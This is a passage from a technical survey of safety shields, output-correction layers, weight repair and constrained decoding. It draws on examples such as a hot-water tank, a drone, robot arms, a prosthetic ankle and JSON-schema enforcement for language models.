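*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats this calculation as a game between the controller and its environment. At each step the environment makes any move the model permits, and the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule. A state is safe if the controller can win from there whatever the environment does, which is stricter than obeying the rule at that moment.

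Let G be the set of states that obey the rule now, and let F(s, a) be the set of states that could follow action a in state s. The calculation starts with S₀ = G and repeatedly removes the states that offer no secure action:

Sₖ₊₁ = {s in Sₖ : F(s, a) ⊆ Sₖ for at least one action a}.

If the number of states is finite, the removals eventually stop. The remaining set, W, contains every safe state, and the shield allows action a in state s exactly when F(s, a) ⊆ W.

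Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open and none when it is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Suppose the tank contains 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the controller's next action is to open it. Opening it breaks no rule immediately, but in the worst case the level rises to 96 litres after one second, 98 after two and 100 after three, which breaks the limit. The controller could prevent this only by closing the valve early, which would break the three-second rule. A checker that predicted the level only one second ahead would have approved the opening and later had no permitted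 action left.

The shield finds the problem by working backwards. The first round removes the states with 98 or 99 litres in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second. The second round removes the states with 96 or 97 litres in which it must stay open for two more seconds, because the water could rise into a state removed in the first round. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to one of these states, so the shield blocks it. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres, since the level can then reach at most 99. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield prevents it from closing below 4 litres.

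Between these limits, the controller can largely optimize for its own goal, which in this example is saving energy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when some environment that fits the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. Only the second works with a closed controller that cannot accept such a list. The proof holds for any safe replacement, but some replacements serve the task better than others. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the controller rank several actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, but a purchased controller may output only a single command. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi,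 Mallik and colleagues use the permitted command closest to the original, and note that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

### Backup controllers, from Simplex to small programs

Engineers used a related design before neural controllers became common. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the machine leaves the region in which the backup can keep it safe. Of the two controllers, engineers have to verify only the simple one. But the module may switch earlier than necessary, because the backup may be unable to handle some states from which a better controller could still follow the rule.

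Shi and colleagues' method, Aegis, also relies on a simple backup, but it decides when to switch in a different way. One of their examples is a pendulum that a controller must balance upright, much as a Segway balances its rider. It starts within 20 degrees of vertical and moves at no more than 20 degrees per second, and it must stay within 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second. If η is the angle and ω the angular velocity, the shield calculates a backup command

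K = θ₁η + θ₂ω.

The shield then compares K with the network's command c. If |c − K| exceeds a threshold λ, the shield sends K to the machine. Otherwise, it sends c.

To find the three numbers, Aegis changes the state and the command slightly, measures the response, and fits a linear model of the motion. A standard method from control engineering supplies initial values for θ₁ and θ₂. Aegis then calculates all the starting states from which the backup would never break the limits, according to the linear model. For the pendulum, the initial values failed when it started at 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second. Aegis adjusted them from −1.902 and 1.000 to −1.913 and 0.989, and the backup then covered every permitted starting state. Finally, Aegis simulates the network and the backup together to find a threshold that prevents violations with few unnecessary interventions. The result was about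 0.22, so when the backup command is −0.30, the network's command passes if it is between −0.52 and −0.08.

Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, self-driving cars and a platoon of four cars. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. They compared Aegis with VRL, an earlier method that predicts the next state and uses a fourth-degree polynomial to test whether it is safe.

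| Average over eight systems | No shield | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 runs | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | None | 473 | 313 |
| Added running time | None | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | None | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Time to build the shield | None | 337 s | 112 s |

Without a shield, violations ranged from 7 for the platoon to 182 for the quadcopter. Aegis intervened 17 times on the platoon and 1,133 times on one of the two systems that balance a pole on a cart. On average, it intervened about once in 16,000 steps.

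Aegis had no violations in experiments, but no proof guarantees this. The proof covers only the backup acting alone from the permitted starting states, under the linear model. In the combined system, the network's commands pass whenever they are close enough to K, and they may take the machine to states the proof does not cover. The choice of threshold is therefore critical. When Shi and colleagues used random thresholds, violations rose to 117 per 1,000 runs, more than with no shield. With a tuned threshold but the initial, unrefined backup, there were 43.

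The shield also made the systems slower to settle. On average, the networks alone took 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, the networks with Aegis took 23.6, and the backups alone took 25.1. The shield therefore removed most of the networks' speed advantage over the backups, even though it rarely intervened.

### When the rule changes

A new rule requires a new shield but no change to the controller. If the tank's valve had to keep each setting for five seconds instead of three, the level could rise by 10 litres before the valve closed again. The shield would then prevent the valve from opening when the level is above 89 litres and from closing when it is below 6. Shi and colleagues needed between 14 seconds and about four minutes to build a complete shield for one of their systems.

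If the controller were replaced, the tank's shield would remain valid, as would the self-correcting layer for ACAS Xu. But Aegis tunes its threshold to a particular network, so an operator would have to repeat the tuning and testing after every vendor update.

Some rules change while the machine is running. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that gains a new rule each time it discovers an obstacle. Covering every combination of 20 possible rules would require 2²⁰ shields, or more than a million, so they instead build one shield per rule in advance and combine the relevant ones as the robot moves.

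A controller that takes only actions permitted by every relevant shield can still reach a state where no action is permitted. Suppose a vehicle that cannot stop or reverse is approaching a passage that ends in a fork. One rule forbids the left branch and another forbids the right. Each shield allows the vehicle to enter the passage because its own rule leaves one branch open, but the two rules together block both branches. The method therefore also removes states with no permitted action, then any states that this leaves without a secure action, and so on.

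Building the individual shields took a few minutes, and combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. This was up to five times faster than calculating a new shield each time, though a few seconds is still too long for many machines.

A new rule can also arrive too late. If the tank's limit dropped to 80 litres just after the valve had opened at 78, the water could pass the new limit before the valve was allowed to close. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe. The robot keeps using its old shield until a new one covers its current state. This guarantees that the robot avoids stationary obstacles but makes it more cautious than it would be with a complete map.

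### Wrong models and large state spaces

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could raise the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction also counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Once the shield observes such behaviour, it permits every action. An operator would need a separate alarm and a fallback for this case.

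*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that builds shields and connects them to common training tools. The user still has to supply the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise. Pranger and Könighofer recommend including only what matters for safety, which can make the model much smaller. The tank's model, for example, needs the water level and the state of the valve, but not the water temperature.

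Even a reduced model can be too large. Corsi and colleagues divide continuous quantities such as position into a grid of cells. With 100 cells per quantity, two quantities give 10,000 combinations. The controller in Shi and colleagues' platoon receives seven quantities, which would give 100 trillion. Larger cells reduce the number of combinations, but the shield has to treat every point in a cell like the most dangerous one, so it blocks more actions that would have been safe.

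Aegis does not need a grid, and it built the platoon's shield in 117 seconds, but it requires motion that a linear model can approximate and a permitted region without holes or separate parts. It can therefore enforce a rule that a car must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane, but not a rule that a robot must avoid a pillar in the middle of a room.

### When some risk is acceptable

The shields described so far guard against every accident that is possible in the model, however unlikely. If nearly every action carries a tiny risk of an accident, such a shield may block most actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that allow an accident with at most a given probability.

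Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of each action assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose an action leads to a state with a 1% risk nine times out of ten, and otherwise to a state with a 20% risk. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9%, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows it. The software stores these risks in a table, and an operator can change the threshold without recalculating them. If no action meets the threshold, the shield that restricts the controller's choices in advance allows the least risky actions.

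However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Three actions that each carry a 4% risk all pass a 5% limit, but together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Heck and colleagues show that a common type of probabilistic shield, which blocks actions that increase the risk by more than a set factor, gives no guarantee about the total risk.

They also prove that no shield can guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit without interfering with some controllers that already obey the rule. For example, suppose a vehicle is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B. At each, one road is safe and the other always ends in a crash. The rule allows a crash probability of up to 50%. A controller that takes the dangerous road only at A obeys the rule, as does one that takes it only at B, but a controller that takes it at both always crashes. At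 A, the shield cannot know what the controller would have done at B. If it allows the dangerous road at both junctions, it fails to stop the controller that always crashes. If it blocks the road at either one, it interferes with a controller that obeys the rule.

Heck and colleagues therefore give the controller less freedom. They build shields from records of past situations and actions, allowing more of these actions as long as the total risk stays within the limit. An operator can collect these records without seeing inside the controller, but a shield that allows a wide range of behaviour may need very many of them. A simpler shield that always assumes the worst about other possible paths also guarantees that the total risk stays within the limit, but in their experiments it gave the controller no more freedom than a traditional shield.

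### Shields that adapt to changed conditions

If the model is incomplete, a shield can improve it from experience. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. The system counts how often each outcome occurs, estimates a range for each probability and periodically recalculates the shield. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

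In a simulated task near a gravity well, agents trained without a shield ended up behaving unsafely in 99.2% of episodes. With the cautious adaptive shield, about 4% of episodes were unsafe. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the shield, above its 5% threshold. The shield there mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous action, and it did not account for risk already taken.

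The shield also has to check far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chose between two roads that each took 100 steps, and the more rewarding one could lead to an unsafe state. Shields that checked 75 or fewer steps ahead left 40.1% of episodes unsafe, the same as with no shield. Shields that checked at least 100 steps ahead left none unsafe, but the agent earned only a little over half as much reward.

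Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in friction, mass or gravity that the controller cannot observe directly. Its shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. The system keeps adjusting the weights to fit the robot's recent movements, without retraining the controller. The shield then predicts the result of several possible actions and rejects those that would bring the robot too close to a hazard.

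The safety margin depends on how wrong recent predictions were. In the basic version, with 99 recorded errors and a target failure rate of 2%, the margin is based on the second-largest error. Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting to new errors. If the margins fail no more than 2% of the time and a safe action is always available, violations occur in at most 2% of steps in the long run. This guarantee is much weaker than a hard constraint, since it would allow 20 violations in 1,000 steps.

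Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with more obstacles and more extreme physical conditions than in training. It balanced safety and task performance better than the existing methods they compared it with. The shield's full check ran in about 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer. The best results came from combining the shield with training that discouraged risky behaviour, but a closed controller cannot be trained this way. Their controller also received the estimated weights as an input and supplied several candidate actions, whereas a purchased one might do neither. Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield could give false confidence if the data used to prepare it does not cover extreme conditions.

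### When the controller meets unfamiliar situations

A controller trained without a shield learned on a machine that carried out all its commands. Once a shield replaces some of them, the machine may enter states that the controller rarely or never met in training. Shi and colleagues note that an intervention can prevent one violation but cause another. An exact shield with a correct model blocks the new violation too, because its guarantee holds whatever the controller does. Aegis has no such guarantee, so its threshold has to work in these new states as well.

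A shielded machine may stay safe but never finish its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) explain in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a shielded robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck. If the controller keeps steering the robot toward a gap narrower than the shield allows, and the shield keeps moving it back, the robot never reaches its destination.

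One solution is for the shield to intervene earlier. If it finds that the controller's plan could become unsafe within a set number of steps, it simulates different routes with its own corrections applied. It uses the results to update a temporary copy of the controller's estimates of each action's value, then uses that copy to choose an action. In simple grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best route. But the method needs access to the controller's value estimates, which a vendor may not provide.

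An operator with full access could instead keep training the controller with the shield on, so that it learned to work with the corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield would have to stay on afterwards, because a controller trained this way may still propose unsafe actions.

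## Drones, robot arms and a prosthetic ankle: adding limits after training or during it

An operator with a closed controller can only add a shield, a layer that checks and corrects its outputs, after training. Developers who own the network can also add the shield before training, so that the network learns with its outputs already corrected, or change the weights until the network keeps to the limits without a shield. Researchers have compared these options on a simulated drone, robot arms and a prosthetic ankle, where the rules limit motion.

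### Projection

A common way to correct a forbidden output is projection, which replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If u is the network's output and C is the set of permitted outputs, the projection is

u* = the point z in C with the smallest distance ‖z − u‖.

An output that is already permitted stays the same. For a single linear limit, a·z ≤ b, there is a direct formula:

u* = u − a × max(0, a·u − b) / ‖a‖².

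Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the example of a network that outputs two numbers, of which the first must be at least as large as the second. This means −z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. If the network outputs (3, 5), then a·u = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, and the projection is

(3, 5) − (−1, 1) × 2/2 = (4, 4).

The output moves a distance of about 1.41. Raising the first number to 5 or lowering the second to 3 would also satisfy the limit but would move the output by 2.

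With several limits there is generally no formula for the nearest point, so HardNet instead moves the output parallel to the boundary of every limit it already satisfies. Suppose the second number also cannot exceed 6. The output (3, 5) satisfies this limit, so HardNet leaves the second number at 5 and raises the first, which gives (5, 5). This is a larger change than necessary, but correcting the output for one limit can never break another. This method requires that all the limits can hold together and that they are linearly independent, so there cannot be more limits than outputs. Each limit can set both a minimum and a maximum.

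### The argument for building the layer in

Training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Because HardNet's correction is a formula, this calculation can include it. If the network in the example raises its first number from 3 to 3.2, the corrected output moves from (4, 4) to (4.1, 4.1), and the calculation shows whether this reduces the error.

But some changes to the network's output have no effect on the corrected output. The projection of (2, 6) is also (4, 4). If the right answer is (5, 3), the corrected output has to move directly away from the boundary, and no small change in the network's output can move it that way, so training stalls at a wrong answer. Min and Azizan reproduced the problem by training a small network on a single example. Adding a second example or taking larger training steps solved it, and they expect it to be rare in practice.

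They argue that enforcing limits separately from learning often reduces performance, because the two cannot be optimized together. One objection is that a built-in limit could make the network less capable. For example, a network that must output a number below 1 could comply by always outputting 0, which would be useless.

Their approximation theorem answers this objection. Suppose the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, and the coefficients of the limits vary continuously across it. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, then networks with the HardNet layer can do the same for every function in that class that obeys the limits. The proof shows that for any permitted target t and any network output u, the corrected output P(u) satisfies

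‖t − P(u)‖ ≤ K‖t − u‖,

where K depends only on the limits. The corrected network can therefore be made as accurate as desired by making the uncorrected one accurate enough. For projection onto the nearest point of a convex set, K is 1, so the correction never moves an output further from a permitted target. In the example, (3, 5) is 2.83 away from the target (5, 3), and (4, 4) is only 1.41 away.

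This inequality also holds for a network trained without the layer. The theorem shows that the layer does not make the network less expressive, but it gives no reason to prefer training with the layer over adding it later. It also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

The case for joint training rests on experiments. In one, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to avoid two obstacles while minimizing a cost function. A controller designed without regard to the obstacles, with a filter added, scored 948. A network trained with HardNet scored 519, and neither broke the safety limits. But the filtered controller had never been trained to minimize the cost function, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from training with HardNet's layer in place.

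Another experiment suggests that a built-in limit helps most when it supplies information missing from the training examples. Min and Azizan trained networks to reproduce a curve from 50 examples that covered only the middle of its range. The mean squared error over the whole range was 0.16 with HardNet and 1.85 with a plain network. When the examples covered the whole range, the error was 0.06 with HardNet and 0.04 with the plain network.

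In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for controllers that learn by trial and error. A controller trained to the optimum with a filter that interferes as little as possible, like the hot-water tank's shield, performs as well as the best possible safe controller when used with the same filter.

### The drone experiment

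In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) compared adding the safety layer during training with adding it afterwards. They trained two versions of the same network, one with the layer and one without, using the same data and starting weights. The network steers a simulated drone through indoor mazes. Every tenth of a second, it outputs a proposed acceleration based on 32 laser distance readings, the drone's velocity, the next waypoint and a recommended velocity. It was trained to imitate up to 83,000 commands from an expert program that had access to the map.

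A planner covers the route with overlapping cells, each of which is an ellipsoid of positions and velocities. Let V be a number that is 0 at the centre of a cell and 1 at its edge. The layer permits an acceleration only if

V(next) ≤ (1 − β)V(now) + β,

where β is between 0 and 1. While the drone is inside the cell, the right-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the drone stays inside.

The permitted accelerations form an ellipse. Finding the nearest point of an ellipse takes repeated calculation, and an approximate answer could lie just outside. The layer avoids this by starting at the centre and moving towards the nearest point in ten steps that all stay inside the ellipse, so even an inexact answer is permitted.

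For the version trained with the layer, the training error was the difference between the corrected acceleration and the expert's. It also included the error of the uncorrected proposal, at a tenth of the weight, to keep training from stalling. Findeisen and colleagues tested each version in 108 flights, covering six unseen narrow mazes, six starting states per maze and three training runs.

| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer added | Trained without layer, no layer |
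|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

The table shows how many flights reached the goal. Six flights hit a wall, all with the version trained with the layer on 10,000 examples and then flown without it. The other unsuccessful flights ran out of time.

With 10,000 examples, adding the layer after training reduced arrivals from 90 to 60. The drone had no collisions in these mazes without the layer, so the layer prevented none. At one bend that Findeisen and colleagues examined, the added layer stopped the drone. The laser readings and the waypoint then stayed the same, so the network kept outputting the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. At this point, the version trained with the layer output a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one. Because the permitted accelerations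 form an ellipse, the forward limit depends on the sideways acceleration, and this combination allowed enough forward acceleration to keep the drone moving.

With more examples, adding the layer afterwards gave better results than training with it. Findeisen and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The expert's commands always obey the limits, so a network that imitates the expert well should need only small corrections, whether or not it was trained with the layer. This could explain why the gap closed, but not why adding the layer afterwards came out ahead.

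The reversal may be due to chance. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, the number of starting states per maze, which suggests that flights from all six usually succeeded or failed together. If so, the experiment has only 18 separate cases, one for each combination of maze and training run. Training with the layer succeeded in seven more cases with 10,000 examples, but in two fewer with 20,000 and one fewer with the full data. The first difference is much stronger evidence than the other two.

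Even with the full data, the layer corrected about two fifths of the network's proposals. Most of these corrections were probably small, since in a separate test the typical forbidden proposal was only about 2% further from the centre of the ellipse than the edge. The ellipse is also stricter than it needs to be, so a correction does not mean the drone was about to crash. Still, imitating an expert that always obeyed the limits did not teach the network to obey them reliably.

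The network still needs its layer after training, as does a controller trained with a shield. Switching the layer off reduced arrivals at every size of training set, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a filter's guarantee does not extend to the network alone.

The layer prevented collisions whether or not the network could navigate. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while flights with it avoided the walls but never reached the goal. In 72 further mazes, the network trained on 10,000 examples without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all 18 collisions but reduced the total number of arrivals. Gusts of wind, which the layer's model leaves out, pushed some drones out of their cells even though every acceleration was permitted.

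### Robot arms

The drone's network is much smaller than the models that now control robot arms. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. Each receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a sequence of several dozen joint positions. Adding a correction after training creates the same mismatch between training and use as adding a shield to a finished controller.

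These models start with random numbers and refine them in 10 or 20 steps. The ActSafeGuard layer shortens any step that would cross a limit, without changing its direction. Suppose the current values are (2, 2), the model proposes a step of (2, 1), and the first value may not exceed 3. Only half the step fits, so the new values are (3, 2.5). Projection would instead take the full step to (4, 3) and then move the result to (3, 3). If the random starting values are within the limits, every later value is too.

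The layer works the same way during training. When a step reaches a limit, proposing a longer step in the same direction has no effect, but changing the direction does. The model therefore learns to move along the limit instead of pushing against it.

Ma and colleagues set the limits from the range of each joint's positions in the training demonstrations and its largest movement in one time step, so every demonstration was within the limits. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations without a layer, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in only 51% of time steps and Fast-WAM in 23%. Some joints had a limit of exactly zero, so even tiny deviations counted as violations. But the results still show that fine-tuning on examples that satisfy a hard constraint is not enough to enforce it.

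The experiment compared ActSafeGuard with three other methods. Projection corrects the trained model's output at each refinement step, while clipping cuts values back to the limits once the output is complete. GaugeFlow is used during training, but it requires fixed limits, so it cannot enforce the speed limits, which depend on the robot's current position. All four methods kept every time step within the limits. The table shows the average success rate on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each.

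| Method | π0.5, position limits | π0.5, position and speed limits | Fast-WAM, average of both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits enforced | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Projection added later | 74.8% | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| Clipping added later | 77.3% | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| GaugeFlow | 75.0% | Not possible | 77.3% (position limits only) |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The last column is an average because two tables in the paper match the Fast-WAM results to different limits. ActSafeGuard did best among the methods that enforce limits, but it beat clipping by only two to five percentage points. Chance could account for a gap of three or four points with this number of trials.

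Ma and colleagues also tested keeping the layer on during training but treating the amount of shortening as fixed, so the model received no information about how its proposals affected that amount. With position and speed limits, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, while clipping the output of a model trained without any layer achieved 90%. A badly integrated layer can therefore perform much worse than clipping added after training. On a second task, with position limits only, success fell only from 97% to 95%.

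Developers can also reduce the mismatch without retraining. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) slow or stop the arm along the path the model planned instead of diverting it around obstacles. The model receives images and joint angles but not speeds, so braking alone does not create an unfamiliar situation. In three simulated tasks with a moving object nearby, the arm succeeded in 91% of runs without protection. Under the same rule against contact, it succeeded in 4% of runs when a filter diverted it and 69% when it braked along the planned path.

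A filter added after training can also leave task performance almost unchanged if it accurately predicts the results of an action. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator increased the safety of fixed robot models by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. Task success for π0.5 changed by less than 3 points on three benchmarks. A filter on a real robot would have to rely on an imperfect model of its surroundings.

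### Changing the weights of a prosthetic ankle

*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that build the limits into the network's weights or structure instead of correcting its outputs. The network controls a powered prosthetic ankle, calculating the ankle angle from sensors on the upper and lower leg. It has three hidden layers of 32 units and learned from one healthy person's recorded walk.

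The study limits the ankle angle to a fixed range and restricts how quickly it can change. It also uses an if-then-else rule, under which the ankle angle must be at most 1 degree or at least 3 degrees when the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees. A doctor might set such a rule to keep a patient out of a harmful position.

In this study, retraining means starting from scratch with all the training data, whereas fine-tuning uses only the inputs that led to violations. For both methods, someone has to label those inputs by hand with permitted angles. REASSURE adds a patch that changes the network's output only in the regions around those inputs.

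Majd and colleagues developed NNRepLayer, a form of weight repair. It searches for new weights in one layer that make the network satisfy the limit on every sample in a chosen set. Among these, it looks for weights that best fit the original training data and stay close to their old values. Unlike the weight repair used on the ACAS Xu networks, NNRepLayer lets units switch on or off as the weights change. This avoids jumps in the output but makes the calculation much slower.

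| Method | Fixed range | Limit on change | If-then-else limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 98% (0.65%) | 98% (0.28%) | 76% (0.12%) | 101–180 s |
| Fine-tuning | 97% (0.95%) | 88% (2.47%) | 72% (0.27%) | 8–25 s |
| REASSURE | 97% (0%) | 19% (85%) | No solution | 14–30 s |
| NNRepLayer | 99% (0.09%) | 98% (0.19%) | 93% (0.11%) | 112–480 s |

The first figure in each cell is the share of violations in the test data that the method corrected. The figure in brackets is the share of previously compliant test samples that broke the limit afterwards. Retraining did almost as well as NNRepLayer on the first two limits but much worse on the if-then-else limit. Majd and colleagues describe the loss for retraining and fine-tuning as almost 30%, but the table shows a drop of 22 percentage points for retraining, from 98% to 76%.

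Part of the difficulty probably comes from the if-then-else limit, which permits angles on both sides of a forbidden band. If one input is labeled 1 degree and a similar input is labeled 3 degrees, a network whose output changes smoothly between them will pass through the band.

NNRepLayer's guarantee covers only the samples used in the repair, which numbered 150 in these experiments. To extend it, Majd and colleagues alternate repair with a program that searches for remaining violations near those samples. For the fixed range, three rounds removed all violations within the larger of the two distances they tested. Larger networks take much longer to repair. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), a fuller account of the same work, reports repair times of up to 10 hours for layers of 256 units. In a 10-minute walking test with one person, the repaired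 network kept to the fixed range and the limit on change.

The study does not compare these methods with a checking layer, which would be simple for the first two limits. To keep the commanded angle between −14 and 24 degrees, the range used in the walking test, a program only has to replace lower values with −14 and higher values with 24. It can limit the change between consecutive commands in the same way. These checks work for every input, whereas the best repair corrected 98% or 99% of violations.

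The if-then-else limit is also harder for a layer to enforce. Moving each forbidden angle to the nearest permitted one would turn 1.9 degrees into 1 and 2.1 degrees into 3, so a difference of 0.2 degrees in the network's output would move the command by 2 degrees, which could break the limit on change. A network that has learned the rule could avoid the problem by moving the ankle past the forbidden band before the thigh reaches the critical angle.

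### When a limit changes after delivery

Suppose a doctor lowers the maximum ankle angle from 24 to 20 degrees after the patient has received the prosthesis.

| Option | Work required | Guarantee afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Layer added after training | Change one number in the layer and test the patient's walk again | All commands |
| Layer present during training | Make the same change and test; retrain if the walk has become worse | All commands |
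| Retraining or fine-tuning | Find inputs that lead to angles above 20 degrees, label them by hand, train, test and install the new weights | None |
| Weight repair | Find the same inputs, calculate new weights with the help of the original training data, test and install them | The repaired samples, or a wider region if a verifier confirms it |

A network trained with a layer that enforces a limit may lose some of its advantage when the limit changes. Oh and colleagues assume that the same filter operates in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes this consistency as critical to its own method, in which robots learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. A new limit brings back some of the mismatch between training and use, and retraining to remove it can take a lot of computing. Ma and colleagues trained π0.5 for 50,000 steps on four high-end processors and Fast-WAM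 for 200,000 steps on eight.

Retraining is less likely to be necessary if the network was trained with many different limits. The drone's limits change each time it enters a new cell, and its training data came from 296 layouts. For a new maze, the planner only has to calculate new cells.

Whether the new limit is tighter or looser also matters. If the doctor later raises the limit from 20 to 28 degrees, a layer on top of an otherwise unrestricted network permits the wider movement immediately, but a network that was retrained or repaired to stay below 20 degrees will tend to keep to the old limit until someone changes its weights again.

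## Machine-readable output: training alone and constrained decoding

Other software often has to read a language model's output. A company might use a model to read invoices and send the supplier, date and total to an accounting program. The program needs them in a fixed format, usually JSON, which puts labelled values between curly brackets, as in `{"total": 120}`. A missing bracket or a polite sentence before the opening bracket can make the program fail. The developer lists the fields and their types in a schema, which serves as the specification, and an exact checker can determine whether a reply matches it.

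OpenAI compared the two remedies on this kind of rule in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them in 93% of tests, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. When OpenAI added constrained decoding, which blocks invalid text as the model writes, the new model scored 100%.

The main providers now offer constrained decoding as a standard feature. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, describes it in the services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three of which it tested. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, recommends the feature over an older mode that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists it as available on all of the company's models.

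### Filtering each token

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around the model picks one and adds it to the text.

Constrained decoding steps in after the model has calculated the probabilities and before the software picks a token. The provider first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text matching the schema. At each step, a program uses the grammar to work out which tokens can come next. It allows a token if at least one complete, valid reply begins with the text so far plus that token. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x and Z is the total probability of the allowed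 tokens, the new probability is

q(x) = p(x) / Z if x is allowed, and q(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the schema requires the total to be a number, and the model has written `{"total": ` so far. The table uses invented probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `12` | 0.45 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `"` | 0.35 | No | 0 |
| `1` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.25 |
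| `unknown` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The quotation mark would begin a text value, which the schema forbids. The two allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.60, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.60. If it picks `12`, the next token may be another digit, a decimal point or the closing bracket, but not a letter.

The check therefore happens during generation. Like the shield on the hot-water tank, it blocks steps that cannot lead to a valid outcome, so the model never has to discard a finished reply and start again.

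The method needs the probabilities of all possible tokens, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's did not provide them. Customers of closed models still depend on the provider to run the filter, and can enforce only the schemas the provider accepts. For example, OpenAI but not Anthropic accepts schemas that refer to themselves, which can describe a web page with sections nested to any depth.

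### Checking the finished reply and trying again

Before providers offered constrained decoding, developers often checked the finished reply and repeated the request if the check failed. This method needs no access to token probabilities and works for any rule a program can check. If each attempt independently has a 93% chance of success, a valid reply takes about 1.08 attempts on average, and the chance that three in a row fail is 0.07³, or about 0.03%.

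But the attempts are not independent, because the 93% is an average over easy and hard formats. A model that gets a schema wrong on the first attempt will probably get it wrong on the second. Suppose the model succeeds 99% of the time on nine tenths of requests and 39% of the time on the rest. The average is still 93%, but all three attempts fail on about 2.3% of requests, 66 times the rate for independent attempts.

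*ExtractBench* includes an extreme case, a schema with 369 fields for the financial reports that US companies file with their regulator. None of the replies were valid, so retrying would have been pointless. The providers' constrained modes did not produce a valid reply either.

### The cost of a new format

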